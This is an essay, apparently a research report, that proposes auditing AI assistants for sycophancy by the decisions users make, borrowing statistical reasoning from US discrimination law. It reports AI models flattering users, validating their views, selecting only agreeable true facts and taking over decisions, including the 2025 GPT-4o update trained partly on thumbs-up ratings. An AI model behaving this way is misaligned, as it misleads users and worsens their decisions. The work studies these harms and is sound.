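# Auditing AI assistants by the decisions their users make

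## Why a harm can show in outcomes but not in any one response

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program built on a large language model that answers requests in ordinary language. People ask assistants for facts, help with writing or code, and advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1 billion people a week and says people ask it and its rivals for advice on subjects including money, job searches, medical questions and legal matters. With that many users, advice that pushes even slightly in one direction changes many decisions.

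An outcome audit judges an assistant by the decisions its users make, and the consequences of those decisions, across many users. Response-level evaluation, the more common method, scores individual answers or conversations without looking at what users do afterward. The two methods can disagree because an assistant can give thousands of answers that each satisfy a careful reader and still lead its users, as a group, to make worse decisions.

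The main suspected cause is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or favour the user's existing view beyond what the evidence supports. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of reported harms and open questions, describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It comes partly from training, because developers tune assistants on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that raters can favour an agreeing response even when it is no more truthful. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and the paper warns against judging an assistant by user approval alone.

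### The idea from employment law

Suppose an employer turns down an applicant and records a plausible reason, such as another candidate having more experience or the vacancy having closed. The reason may well be true. But someone could read a thousand of these files, find a plausible reason in every one, and never notice that the firm turned down Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with similar records, because that difference shows only when rejection rates are compared across the files.

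In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a national trucking company, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted both halves of this reasoning. It observed that an isolated decision to reject a minority applicant does not show that race was the reason. But of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, while those groups made up 5% and 4% of its whole workforce. The company had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began. It said it chose the best-qualified people, but the Court held that such general assurances could not explain the pattern. The Court gave weight both to these figures and to witnesses' accounts of more than 40 specific instances of discrimination.

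*Teamsters* concerned disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. It requires a discriminatory motive, which a court may sometimes infer from the difference in treatment. Disparate impact, which requires no motive, occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another. It is unlawful when the employer cannot justify the rule.

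The founding case on disparate impact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power's station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. In 1965 the company dropped that policy but began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. On the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also added two aptitude tests for new recruits to the other departments. These requirements applied to white and Black workers alike. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set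 of tests that included the same two.

When Duke Power refused a worker a transfer for lacking a diploma, the worker's file was accurate and in order. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute this. It still ruled against the company, because the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power could not show this, since it had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted good work, and employees without diplomas were still doing well in the departments concerned. Under this reasoning, a gap in rates is grounds for questioning a practice, but a good enough reason can justify it.

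Advice is more like the judgement of a supervisor who weighs each case than like a fixed diploma rule. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of judgement in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the opinions of supervisors who knew the candidates. The trial court accepted a legitimate reason for each of the four decisions and dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court held that disparate-impact analysis can also apply to discretionary judgements, and sent the case back because neither lower court had evaluated the statistics in that way. The legitimate reasons for the four decisions therefore had not settled the case, though the Court did not find that the bank had discriminated.

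Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing it, though the statute and court precedents remain. The statistical reasoning does not depend on enforcement.

### People deciding whether to leave a job

In a hypothetical case, many people ask the same assistant whether to leave a salaried job and start a business. Two of them have similar circumstances: nine months of savings, a mortgage, one interested client and a skill that employers want. One mentions that she is inclined to leave, the other that he is inclined to stay.

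The assistant tells her that nine months is a reasonable runway, that many founders begin without any clients, and that she could find another job if the business failed. It suggests a date by which to stop if no revenue has come in. It tells him that one interested client is not yet a customer base, that the mortgage is due even if clients pay late, that he could test the idea at weekends, and that he can reconsider in a year. Both answers are accurate and courteous, and a sensible human adviser might have written either. Across all the users, though, people hear mostly reasons for the choice they were already inclined to make.

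The legal categories only partly fit this case. The assistant treats people differently according to what they have revealed, which looks like disparate treatment, but there may be no motive behind it. One neutral habit, such as being supportive, could produce both answers. Being inclined to leave a job is also not a protected characteristic. The more important difference for method is that an assistant only advises and the user decides, whereas an employer's rejection is itself the applicant's loss. An auditor therefore has to show that the advice changed the decision, and hiring cases rarely require comparable proof.

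### What a reader of one answer is missing

A reviewer who sees only the answer to the woman inclined to go cannot tell whether it is sycophantic. The answer leans towards going, which might be selective emphasis or sound judgement about someone with savings, a client and a marketable skill. Her inclination is also evidence, since she knows things about her work and her temperament that she did not type. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, starts from the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence, so some movement towards that opinion is correct. To call the answer sycophantic, the reviewer would need to know what the assistant would have written if she had leaned the other way.

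Suppose, using invented figures, that a balanced assistant gives mostly reasons to go in 50% of its answers, whatever the user's inclination. A slanted assistant does so in 65% of its answers to people inclined to go and 35% of its answers to people inclined to stay. The reviewer has seen one answer, which gave mostly reasons to go to someone inclined to go. The slanted assistant is only 1.3 times as likely as the balanced one to give that answer (0.65 ÷ 0.50), so the answer is almost no evidence of a slant.

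Across 1,000 answers, 500 to each camp, about 325 people in one camp and 175 in the other get mostly reasons to go from the slanted assistant, a gap of 150. With a balanced assistant, the expected gap is zero, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25 + 500 × 0.25), or about 16. A gap of 150 is more than nine standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a difference between the camps might explain it. If the people inclined to go had larger savings, a good adviser would also have given them more reasons to go.

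Checking each statement for truth does not solve this problem. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a chatbot that never states a falsehood. In each round, a simulated user voices an opinion, and the chatbot mentions one of two relevant facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports that opinion. The user updates their beliefs by the rules of probability but assumes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. The rate rose with sycophancy and was already significantly above the impartial baseline when one reply in ten was sycophantic.

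Chandra and colleagues then fully warned the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Warned users were misled less often, but a sycophant limited to true statements harmed them more than one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect that selective use of the truth is harder to detect statistically than fabrication. Because the simulations model ideal reasoners, they show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it works on real people.

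Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested for this kind of harm in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might then see 8-10-12, a true example that fits the guess and does nothing to correct it. Of the participants who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the examples came from a random list, 8.4% when the chatbot picked examples to fit their guess, and 5.9% when the chatbot had no special instructions about which examples to give. When the chatbot picked examples to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, which is not reliably better than 8.4%. The clearest result is the gap between random examples and the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. A number puzzle is very different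 from a career decision, but it has a known right answer, which made the harm visible.

### What response-level evaluation does well

Reading individual answers is still useful. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates an AI system's first-order effects, such as whether its immediate output is accurate or toxic, from the second-order effects that follow when people use it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, suit first-order questions. Developers can run them at scale, repeat them on every new version and finish before release.

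Some harms are visible in a single response. If the assistant invents a tax exemption for new businesses, a reviewer can look it up. Instructions for making a weapon are plainly dangerous, and an audit should count them without waiting for someone to be injured. Some sycophancy is also visible in a single response. A tester can ask a question with a known answer, object to the assistant's correct reply and see whether it gives way. Batista and Griffiths cite one such study, by Fanous and colleagues, in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In another, by Wang and colleagues, models from seven families agreed with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply said "I believe the answer is X".

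Those tests need known correct answers, and there is none for whether a particular person should leave a job. An outcome audit adds evidence on such questions. It is slower, because outcomes such as business failure take years to appear, and it needs data on people's lives that a benchmark does not. It would be a poor way to catch factual errors such as an invented tax exemption.

### The steps of an audit

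Applying the methods used to study employment discrimination to sycophancy is still largely a proposal. Georgetown Law lists, as an open question for companies, what assessment they have made of how sycophancy may affect people's decisions. Researchers have tried parts of this approach. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tests whether sycophancy on benchmarks carries over into what users think or produce. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument supporting the user's leaning than one opposing it, yet users with opposite leanings ended up closer together than people who had decided without it. Measuring a slant in an assistant's answers, even accurately, is therefore not enough to establish how it affects users' decisions.

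For the job-leaving case, a full audit would run as follows.

1. The auditor chooses which decisions and consequences to count, and collects the data. These include each user's initial leaning, the choice the user was inclined to make before consulting the assistant.
2. The auditor fixes a counterfactual baseline: what the same users would have decided under a stated alternative, such as no assistant, another assistant or a human adviser.
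3. The auditor compares outcome rates between groups of users, with measures such as the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb for when a gap in selection rates deserves suspicion.
4. The auditor sends the assistant pairs of requests that differ in one feature only, such as the stated leaning, and checks whether the plans it endorsed for one group succeed as often as those it endorsed for another.
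5. The auditor separates the assistant's effect from everything else that differs between the groups, such as savings.
6. The auditor checks the design against the known blind spots of employment audits.
7. The auditor judges whether the effect that remains is a harm, since a person who leaves a job because of an assistant's advice may be better off for it.

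## Choosing the outcome and collecting the data

An auditor studying the job-leaving advice can choose from at least five outcomes. The easiest to measure is user approval, which is whether the woman inclined to leave clicked the thumbs-up button under her answer. A survey could measure her stated intention by asking what she now plans to do. The other three are the decision itself (whether she resigned), its result (whether the business was supporting her two years later) and lasting change in her, such as a new habit of consulting the assistant before talking to friends who might object.

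Among these outcomes, those closer to the harm that the auditor is looking for take more time and money to measure and have more possible causes besides the advice. A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds of the answer, whereas a business can fail two years later because its only client went bankrupt.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Measuring user approval takes almost no extra work, because developers already collect ratings. But ratings miss any harm that users enjoy or have not yet noticed, and they misled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.

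On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts without any users. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

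Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good quantitative results and launched. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

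An A/B test is a good way to compare two versions of an assistant, but OpenAI's failed because it measured users' approval. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model then did well on a test that counted thumbs-ups, but this was likely whether or not its advice had improved, because it had been trained partly to earn them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's accounts include no figures on what users did after talking to the model, so we don't know how many decisions the update changed.

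### Stated intention

Asking users what they plan to do takes only one survey question, and the answer concerns the decision more directly than a rating does. But a person who has just had an encouraging conversation may say she will resign and then not do it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people who talked to a neutral one. They also felt better after the conversations and rated them as more helpful. Intentions that rise along with mood and approval may be just as unreliable a guide to what people do, and only a later check on behaviour would settle whether they are.

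### Decisions, as far as a transcript shows them

Conversation logs seem like an easy way to learn what users decided, since some users come back and report what they did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took this approach further than anyone before them. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

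A small language model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three kinds of potential harm. Reality distortion potential means that the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand their moral judgements to the assistant, and action distortion potential arises when they hand over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% in software development.

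These rates are approximate. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rates also measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to do. Sharma and colleagues searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who had sent a message drafted by Claude and returned to say "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted belief in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably lower bounds, because the method detects regret only if the user expresses it in the same transcript. A woman who resigns in March and regrets it in October will probably either start a new conversation or not mention it to the assistant.

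Many users will feel no regret. Most of those who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was still above average where users had taken on a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their values, and the latter conversations often contained expressions of regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings once they have recognised a harm. The comparison cannot show that distortion causes approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

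To observe decisions reliably, an auditor has to follow users after the conversation or consult records kept elsewhere. This is expensive, but a decision is the earliest outcome at which something in the user's life has changed. An auditor who records a decision still doesn't know whether it was a good one.

### Results and lasting change

Measuring results addresses that question, but it takes a long time. By the time a new business has succeeded or failed, the assistant its founder used will have gone through many versions. Researchers can shorten the wait by simulating a result such as lifetime wealth, but then they have to trust the simulation. Effects on decisions also don't always match effects on results. In a UK AI Security Institute trial, people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve.

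Lasting change is the hardest outcome to define. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that to show a person has changed, a researcher must compare them with similar people who had a different history, at a stated time after the interaction. Someone who performs worse when an assistant is taken away may simply miss a useful tool, as an accountant would miss a spreadsheet. A difference between the groups can also appear because the comparison group keeps learning while the assistant's users do not, even if the users are no worse than before.

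How well people perform while using an assistant is a poor guide to such changes. In a classroom experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, an AI tutor greatly improved students' practice results but produced no corresponding gain in a later exam taken without it. In another study they discuss, medical trainees who had received AI advice later repeated the AI's systematic error when deciding without it, though they scored slightly higher on cases where the AI had been right.

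Ibrahim and colleagues looked for lasting change in users' relationships. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants in all, and preregistered each one by publishing their plans before collecting data. In one of the shorter studies, compared with people who had talked to a neutral assistant, people who had a single conversation with a sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. In another, participants tried three unlabeled styles of assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

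The longitudinal study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group with no assistant. The groups with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering, or had taken, a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most damage there. Everyday use may therefore produce smaller effects.

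At the start, people preferred to take advice from close friends and family rather than from the assistant. This preference was weaker after using a sycophantic assistant than after using a neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group (d = 0.20). If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

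The effects were small and appeared on only some measures. The preference for advice was one of four primary outcomes, and the other three (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) showed no significant difference from the neutral group. Social satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure, and the time people spent with others did not change (d = −0.03). Measurement stopped at the end of the three weeks, so the study cannot show whether the shifts last after the conversations end. It does show that a trial can detect changes in users that ratings of answers would miss.

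For the job-leaving audit, the decision is the most sensible main outcome. It is definite, users make it within months, and the auditor can check it. Measuring results and lasting change requires a longer follow-up, which the auditor could do for a smaller sample.

### The fields an audit needs

The auditor needs a row of data for each person, whatever the main outcome is. Most of the fields are hard to add later, though naming them is easy.

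| Field | In the job-leaving case | What the auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial leaning | How inclined the person is to leave, before any advice | Tell whether the advice moved people or echoed them |
| Exposure | Model version, system prompt, memory settings and the conversation | Attribute an effect to a particular assistant |
| Decision | Whether the person resigned | Get beyond approval and intention |
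| Date of the decision | The day the person gave notice | Confirm that the advice came first |
| Later results | Income, survival of the business and regret, at fixed intervals | Judge how the decision turned out |
| User traits | Savings, dependants, occupation, age, sex and race | Compare groups, or allow for differences between them |
| The same data for non-users | All of the above, except exposure | Estimate what people decide without the assistant |

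Timing matters most for the initial leaning, which the auditor should record before users receive advice. Suppose 500 people are inclined to leave and 500 to stay, and the assistant persuades 100 of the second group to leave. If the auditor asks about leanings only afterwards, those 100 may say they had been inclined to leave all along. The auditor would then count 600 people who leaned towards leaving and 600 who left, and conclude that the advice had changed nobody's mind. The auditor should also ask about leanings on a form that the assistant does not receive. What users choose to tell the assistant about their leaning is a separate fact and part of the exposure.

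The GPT-4o episode shows why recording only that someone "used ChatGPT" is too coarse a measure of exposure. Within about five days, a person using GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have used the old version, the update, the update with a revised system prompt, and the old version again. An auditor who recorded only the product and the month would average over all of them. Users' experiences also differ because of memory, the feature that carries details from one conversation into the next. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Ibrahim and colleagues removed this source of variation by resetting the chat history after every conversation.

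The date of a decision shows whether it came before or after the assistant's advice. If someone resigned on Monday and asked on Tuesday whether resigning was wise, the assistant's encouragement cannot have caused the decision. Dates also let the auditor check whether each business failed within the same length of time.

### What US employers have had to record

Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, dealt with part of this problem by requiring employers, unions and employment agencies to keep records that bear on whether they have discriminated. They must also file whatever reports the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) prescribes. The main report, the EEO-1, dates from 1966. It applies to companies with at least 100 employees and to federal contractors with at least 50 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S.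 Workers*). Each year they report how many men and women, and how many people of each race and ethnicity, work in each of ten broad job categories.

The EEO-1 counts employees but not applicants, so it can't be used to calculate selection rates. A separate report on apprenticeship programmes does count applicants. The EEO-1 does support comparisons like the one in *Teamsters* between a company's long-distance drivers and its whole workforce. The EEOC has also used it to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). Coarse figures on everyone can thus help investigators choose which individual files to examine.

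In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and five related reports, along with the duty to keep the records behind them. The EEOC argues in its notice that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to make their numbers look better, that requiring employers to classify people by race may be unconstitutional, and that the reports' burden outweighs their benefit. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights organisations replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination.

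The EEOC could still request records from a particular employer while investigating a charge of discrimination. But a charge starts with somebody who suspects discrimination, and each rejected applicant may have received a believable reason. This is a serious limitation when a harm shows only in aggregate. The EEOC's worry about incentives applies to assistants too, because a developer that had to report the gap between users with opposite leanings could shrink it by making the advice too vague to influence anyone.

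Title VII's record-keeping duty does not cover the advice that a company's chatbot gives the public. An employer also knows whom it hired because it made the decision, while a developer knows what its assistant wrote but usually never learns whether the user resigned.

### Privacy, consent and missing answers

A file that links a person's doubts about her job to her savings and resignation date is sensitive. Her conversation may also describe a partner or employer who never agreed to take part.

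Sharma and colleagues protected users' privacy with Clio, a tool in which language models label conversations, group similar ones and summarize each group. The summaries include illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotations. Clio works well for counting kinds of conversation, but an outcome audit has to connect conversations to a particular user's decision, and an auditor cannot match a summary of many conversations to one person's resignation. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow a user across conversations. Claude's ordinary conversations are kept for a limited period, which is too short for a study of businesses that take years to fail.

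Auditors therefore need people's consent to follow them individually, preferably given before the first conversation and naming the outside records to be used. A third party could match each volunteer's account to payroll data or a business register, remove names and account details, and pass coded rows to the auditor. This would keep users' incomes from the developer and their identities from the auditor. But people who agree may differ from those who refuse. For example, someone who hasn't told their employer that they plan to resign has a good reason to refuse.

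Surveys avoid the matching but have other errors. Most outcomes in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues were self-reported, including how much time participants spent with others. Memory and pride can distort such answers. The advice can too, if a flattering assistant leaves users with a better opinion of their choices. A resignation is easier to verify than a feeling, which is another reason to prefer it as the main outcome.

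Drop-out biases the results when the people who leave a study differ from those who stay. Suppose that 40% of the businesses started by one assistant's users fail, and that the final survey is answered by half of the founders whose business failed and 90% of the others. Of 1,000 founders, 200 will report failure and 540 survival, for a measured failure rate of 27%. If a second assistant's users had a true failure rate of 20%, the same response pattern would give a measured rate of 12%. The measured difference between the assistants would then be 15 points, although the real difference is 20.

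In the longitudinal study, 15.7% of people in the assistant groups did not complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the group without an assistant did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in drop-out across conditions, but their test result is consistent with a comparison of only three groups, presumably the three that had an assistant. This is reassuring for comparisons between sycophantic and neutral assistants, but less so for comparisons with people who had no assistant.

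### Who holds the data

No single party has the complete record of a user's decision. If a user resigns from her job, for example, the developer has the conversation, the model version, the system prompt and the memory settings, while employers and tax authorities have evidence of the resignation and her later income. Only the user knows which way she was leaning at first and whether she regrets the outcome.

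Outside researchers have three main ways to get the data the developer holds. The first is to work with the developer, as in *Who's in Charge?*, two of whose four authors came from outside Anthropic. The paper includes its prompts and rating scales but no raw user data, so other researchers can apply the method to conversations they already have but can't repeat the count on the original 1.5 million.

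The second route is for researchers to run an assistant themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues used one GPT-4o model and varied its instructions, with an extra step to strip affirming language from the neutral version. They knew exactly what each participant had received and could assign people at random. This setup is less realistic, because the participants are paid volunteers discussing set topics rather than people who open a consumer app because they are thinking of resigning. The third route is to ask users to export and donate their own chat histories. These show real use, but the sample depends on who volunteers, and researchers get the histories too late to record which way users were leaning before the advice.

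### What current proposals collect

Two proposals from 2026 that aim to measure AI's effects on people collect quite different data. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns expert views of helpful and harmful behaviour into 809 pass-or-fail measures. For each measure, a language model simulates a user in three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and talks to ten AI models, producing 48,540 conversations in total. Another language model judges whether the behaviour occurred. The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

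One of these conversations resembles the job-leaving case. A simulated user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and an offer that meant relocating. The model, GPT-5.6 Terra, first helped weigh the options. When the user got frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." ImpactBench treats this as a failure because the model took over the user's decision. Because the user was simulated, we can't tell from the conversation whether a real user would have followed the advice or been better off for doing so.

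ImpactBench therefore measures the behaviour of models as a proxy for effects on people. Majority ratings by outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts read the same simulated conversations, so this checks only how the behaviour was scored. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know the long-term consequences of the behaviours they score, and write that evaluation should ultimately connect behaviour to validated human outcomes. Until someone makes that connection, ImpactBench is most useful for finding behaviours worth an outcome audit.

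FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, would include people in AI evaluations. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which large remote panels carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Software would log whether participants used the system or ignored it, how many steps they took and whether they overrode its recommendations. Participants would also report how they adapted its output or worked around it. Scripted chatbots would complete the same scenarios so that evaluators could see where automated tests differ from human use.

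Unlike ImpactBench, FRAME observes human behaviour directly, including some decisions, but participants make those decisions in set scenarios. It uses proxy tasks so that high-stakes questions do not expose anyone to harm. For example, a participant can choose to leave a fictional job without affecting their real one. Repeated waves of studies are meant to detect slower changes, such as growing deference to the system. The plan does not identify individual participants, which protects them but prevents an auditor from matching their sessions to later earnings. An auditor could use FRAME's session logs and participant reports for the exposure field, but would still have to follow consenting users until they resigned or decided to stay.

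## Choosing the counterfactual baseline

Suppose an auditor has followed 1,000 users of an assistant until each resigned or decided to stay. Before asking for advice, 500 were inclined to leave their jobs and 500 were inclined to stay. Of those inclined to leave, 60% resigned, compared with 20% of those inclined to stay. The divergence, meaning the gap in final decisions between users who began with opposite leanings, is 40 percentage points. These figures do not show that the assistant had any effect, because people who want to leave a job are more likely to leave it even without advice.

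To find an effect, the auditor has to compare the 40-point gap with the gap that some alternative would have produced. If similar people who got no advice would have resigned at rates of 70% and 15%, a gap of 55 points, then the assistant narrowed the gap by 15 points. If similar people who used a neutral assistant would have resigned at rates of 50% and 25%, a gap of 25 points, then the assistant under audit widened it by 15 points. Both results could be true of the same assistant and the same 1,000 people, so "the assistant influenced its users" has no definite meaning until the auditor specifies the alternative.

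An auditor of an AI assistant has several counterfactual baselines to choose from. Employment cases seldom raise this difficulty, because the alternative to rejecting an applicant is hiring them.

### Six possible baselines

| What the user has instead | What the auditor learns in the job-leaving case | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Whether consulting the assistant changes who resigns | Whether a better assistant would have helped more |
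| A neutral assistant | Whether the slant in the advice changes who resigns | Whether either assistant is better than deciding alone |
| A challenging assistant | How much depends on the assistant's attitude to the user's plan | Whether the agreement or the challenge made the difference |
| The previous model version | Whether an update changed who resigns | Any harm that both versions cause |
| A human adviser | Whether users would decide differently after asking a person | Whether a different person would have advised them differently |
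| A chat about something unrelated | Whether advice on the problem matters, beyond the experience of chatting | What users would have done without chatting at all |

For a no-advice baseline, a researcher can send participants straight to a decision, but outside an experiment, people without an assistant often ask a spouse or search the web. An auditor should let the comparison group do these things when the goal is to learn what would happen if the assistant disappeared, but not when the goal is to isolate the effect of the advice.

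The assistant's previous version is the easiest baseline for a developer to use, because the developer can run both versions at once, as OpenAI did before launching its GPT-4o update. Even if OpenAI had measured a better outcome than thumbs-up ratings, that test could only have shown whether the update was worse than the version it replaced. If both versions had led people into the same bad decisions, the measured difference would have been zero.

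### Human advice and a disapproving chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used two of these baselines in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They compared the answers of 11 models with human answers, then compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

For the comparison with humans, they gathered 3,027 advice questions that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit and occasionally in advice columns, and measured how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They also used 2,000 Reddit posts from people who had asked whether they were in the wrong in a dispute and were told they were. A third set held 6,560 statements that mentioned a potentially harmful act, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

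The headline result, published in *Science*, is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figures behind it are differences in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. The underlying rates appear in a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). On the advice questions, humans endorsed the user in 39% of the answers that took a clear position, while the 11 models ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. The gap is 48 points, which means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. The overall figure of 49 matches the average gap across the three sets of questions, which had gaps of 48, 51 and 47 points.

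Those three numbers rest on different human baselines. For the Reddit disputes, the baseline is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and they sided with the poster in 51% of cases, about as often as a coin toss would have. To separate sycophancy from poor moral judgement, one would also need their verdicts on posts where the community had sided with the poster. For the harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues list no human answers, and the 47 is the models' endorsement rate.

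The advice questions give the most informative comparison, but the result depends on which answers count. Most answers, human and AI, neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, and the researchers excluded these because human raters could not classify them reliably. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of all its answers, compared with 12% for humans, but with the unclear answers excluded the rates are 91% and 39%. When the researchers counted every answer, two of the 11 models fell below the human rate and the other nine stayed above it. The finding that most models endorse users more often than these human advisers do is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the difference is less certain. The advisers were also strangers writing in public, and a friend might be gentler.

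The experiments tested how endorsement affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants each imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four disputes. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

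After the live chats, people with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where that willingness was 28% lower in one experiment and 21% lower in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

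One experiment also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but its effect on their judgement did not change detectably. This suggests that a flattering friend could do as much damage as a flattering chatbot, and that the argument against the chatbot depends on how often it flatters.

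What the experiments cannot show is how either chatbot compares with no advice. The measured difference has two parts:

supportive − disapproving = (supportive − no advice) + (no advice − disapproving)

In the live chats, the difference between the supportive and disapproving chatbots was about one point. The supportive chatbot might have caused all of it by making people more self-righteous, the disapproving one might have caused all of it by making them humbler, or each might have caused part of it. Without a group that got no advice, nobody can tell which.

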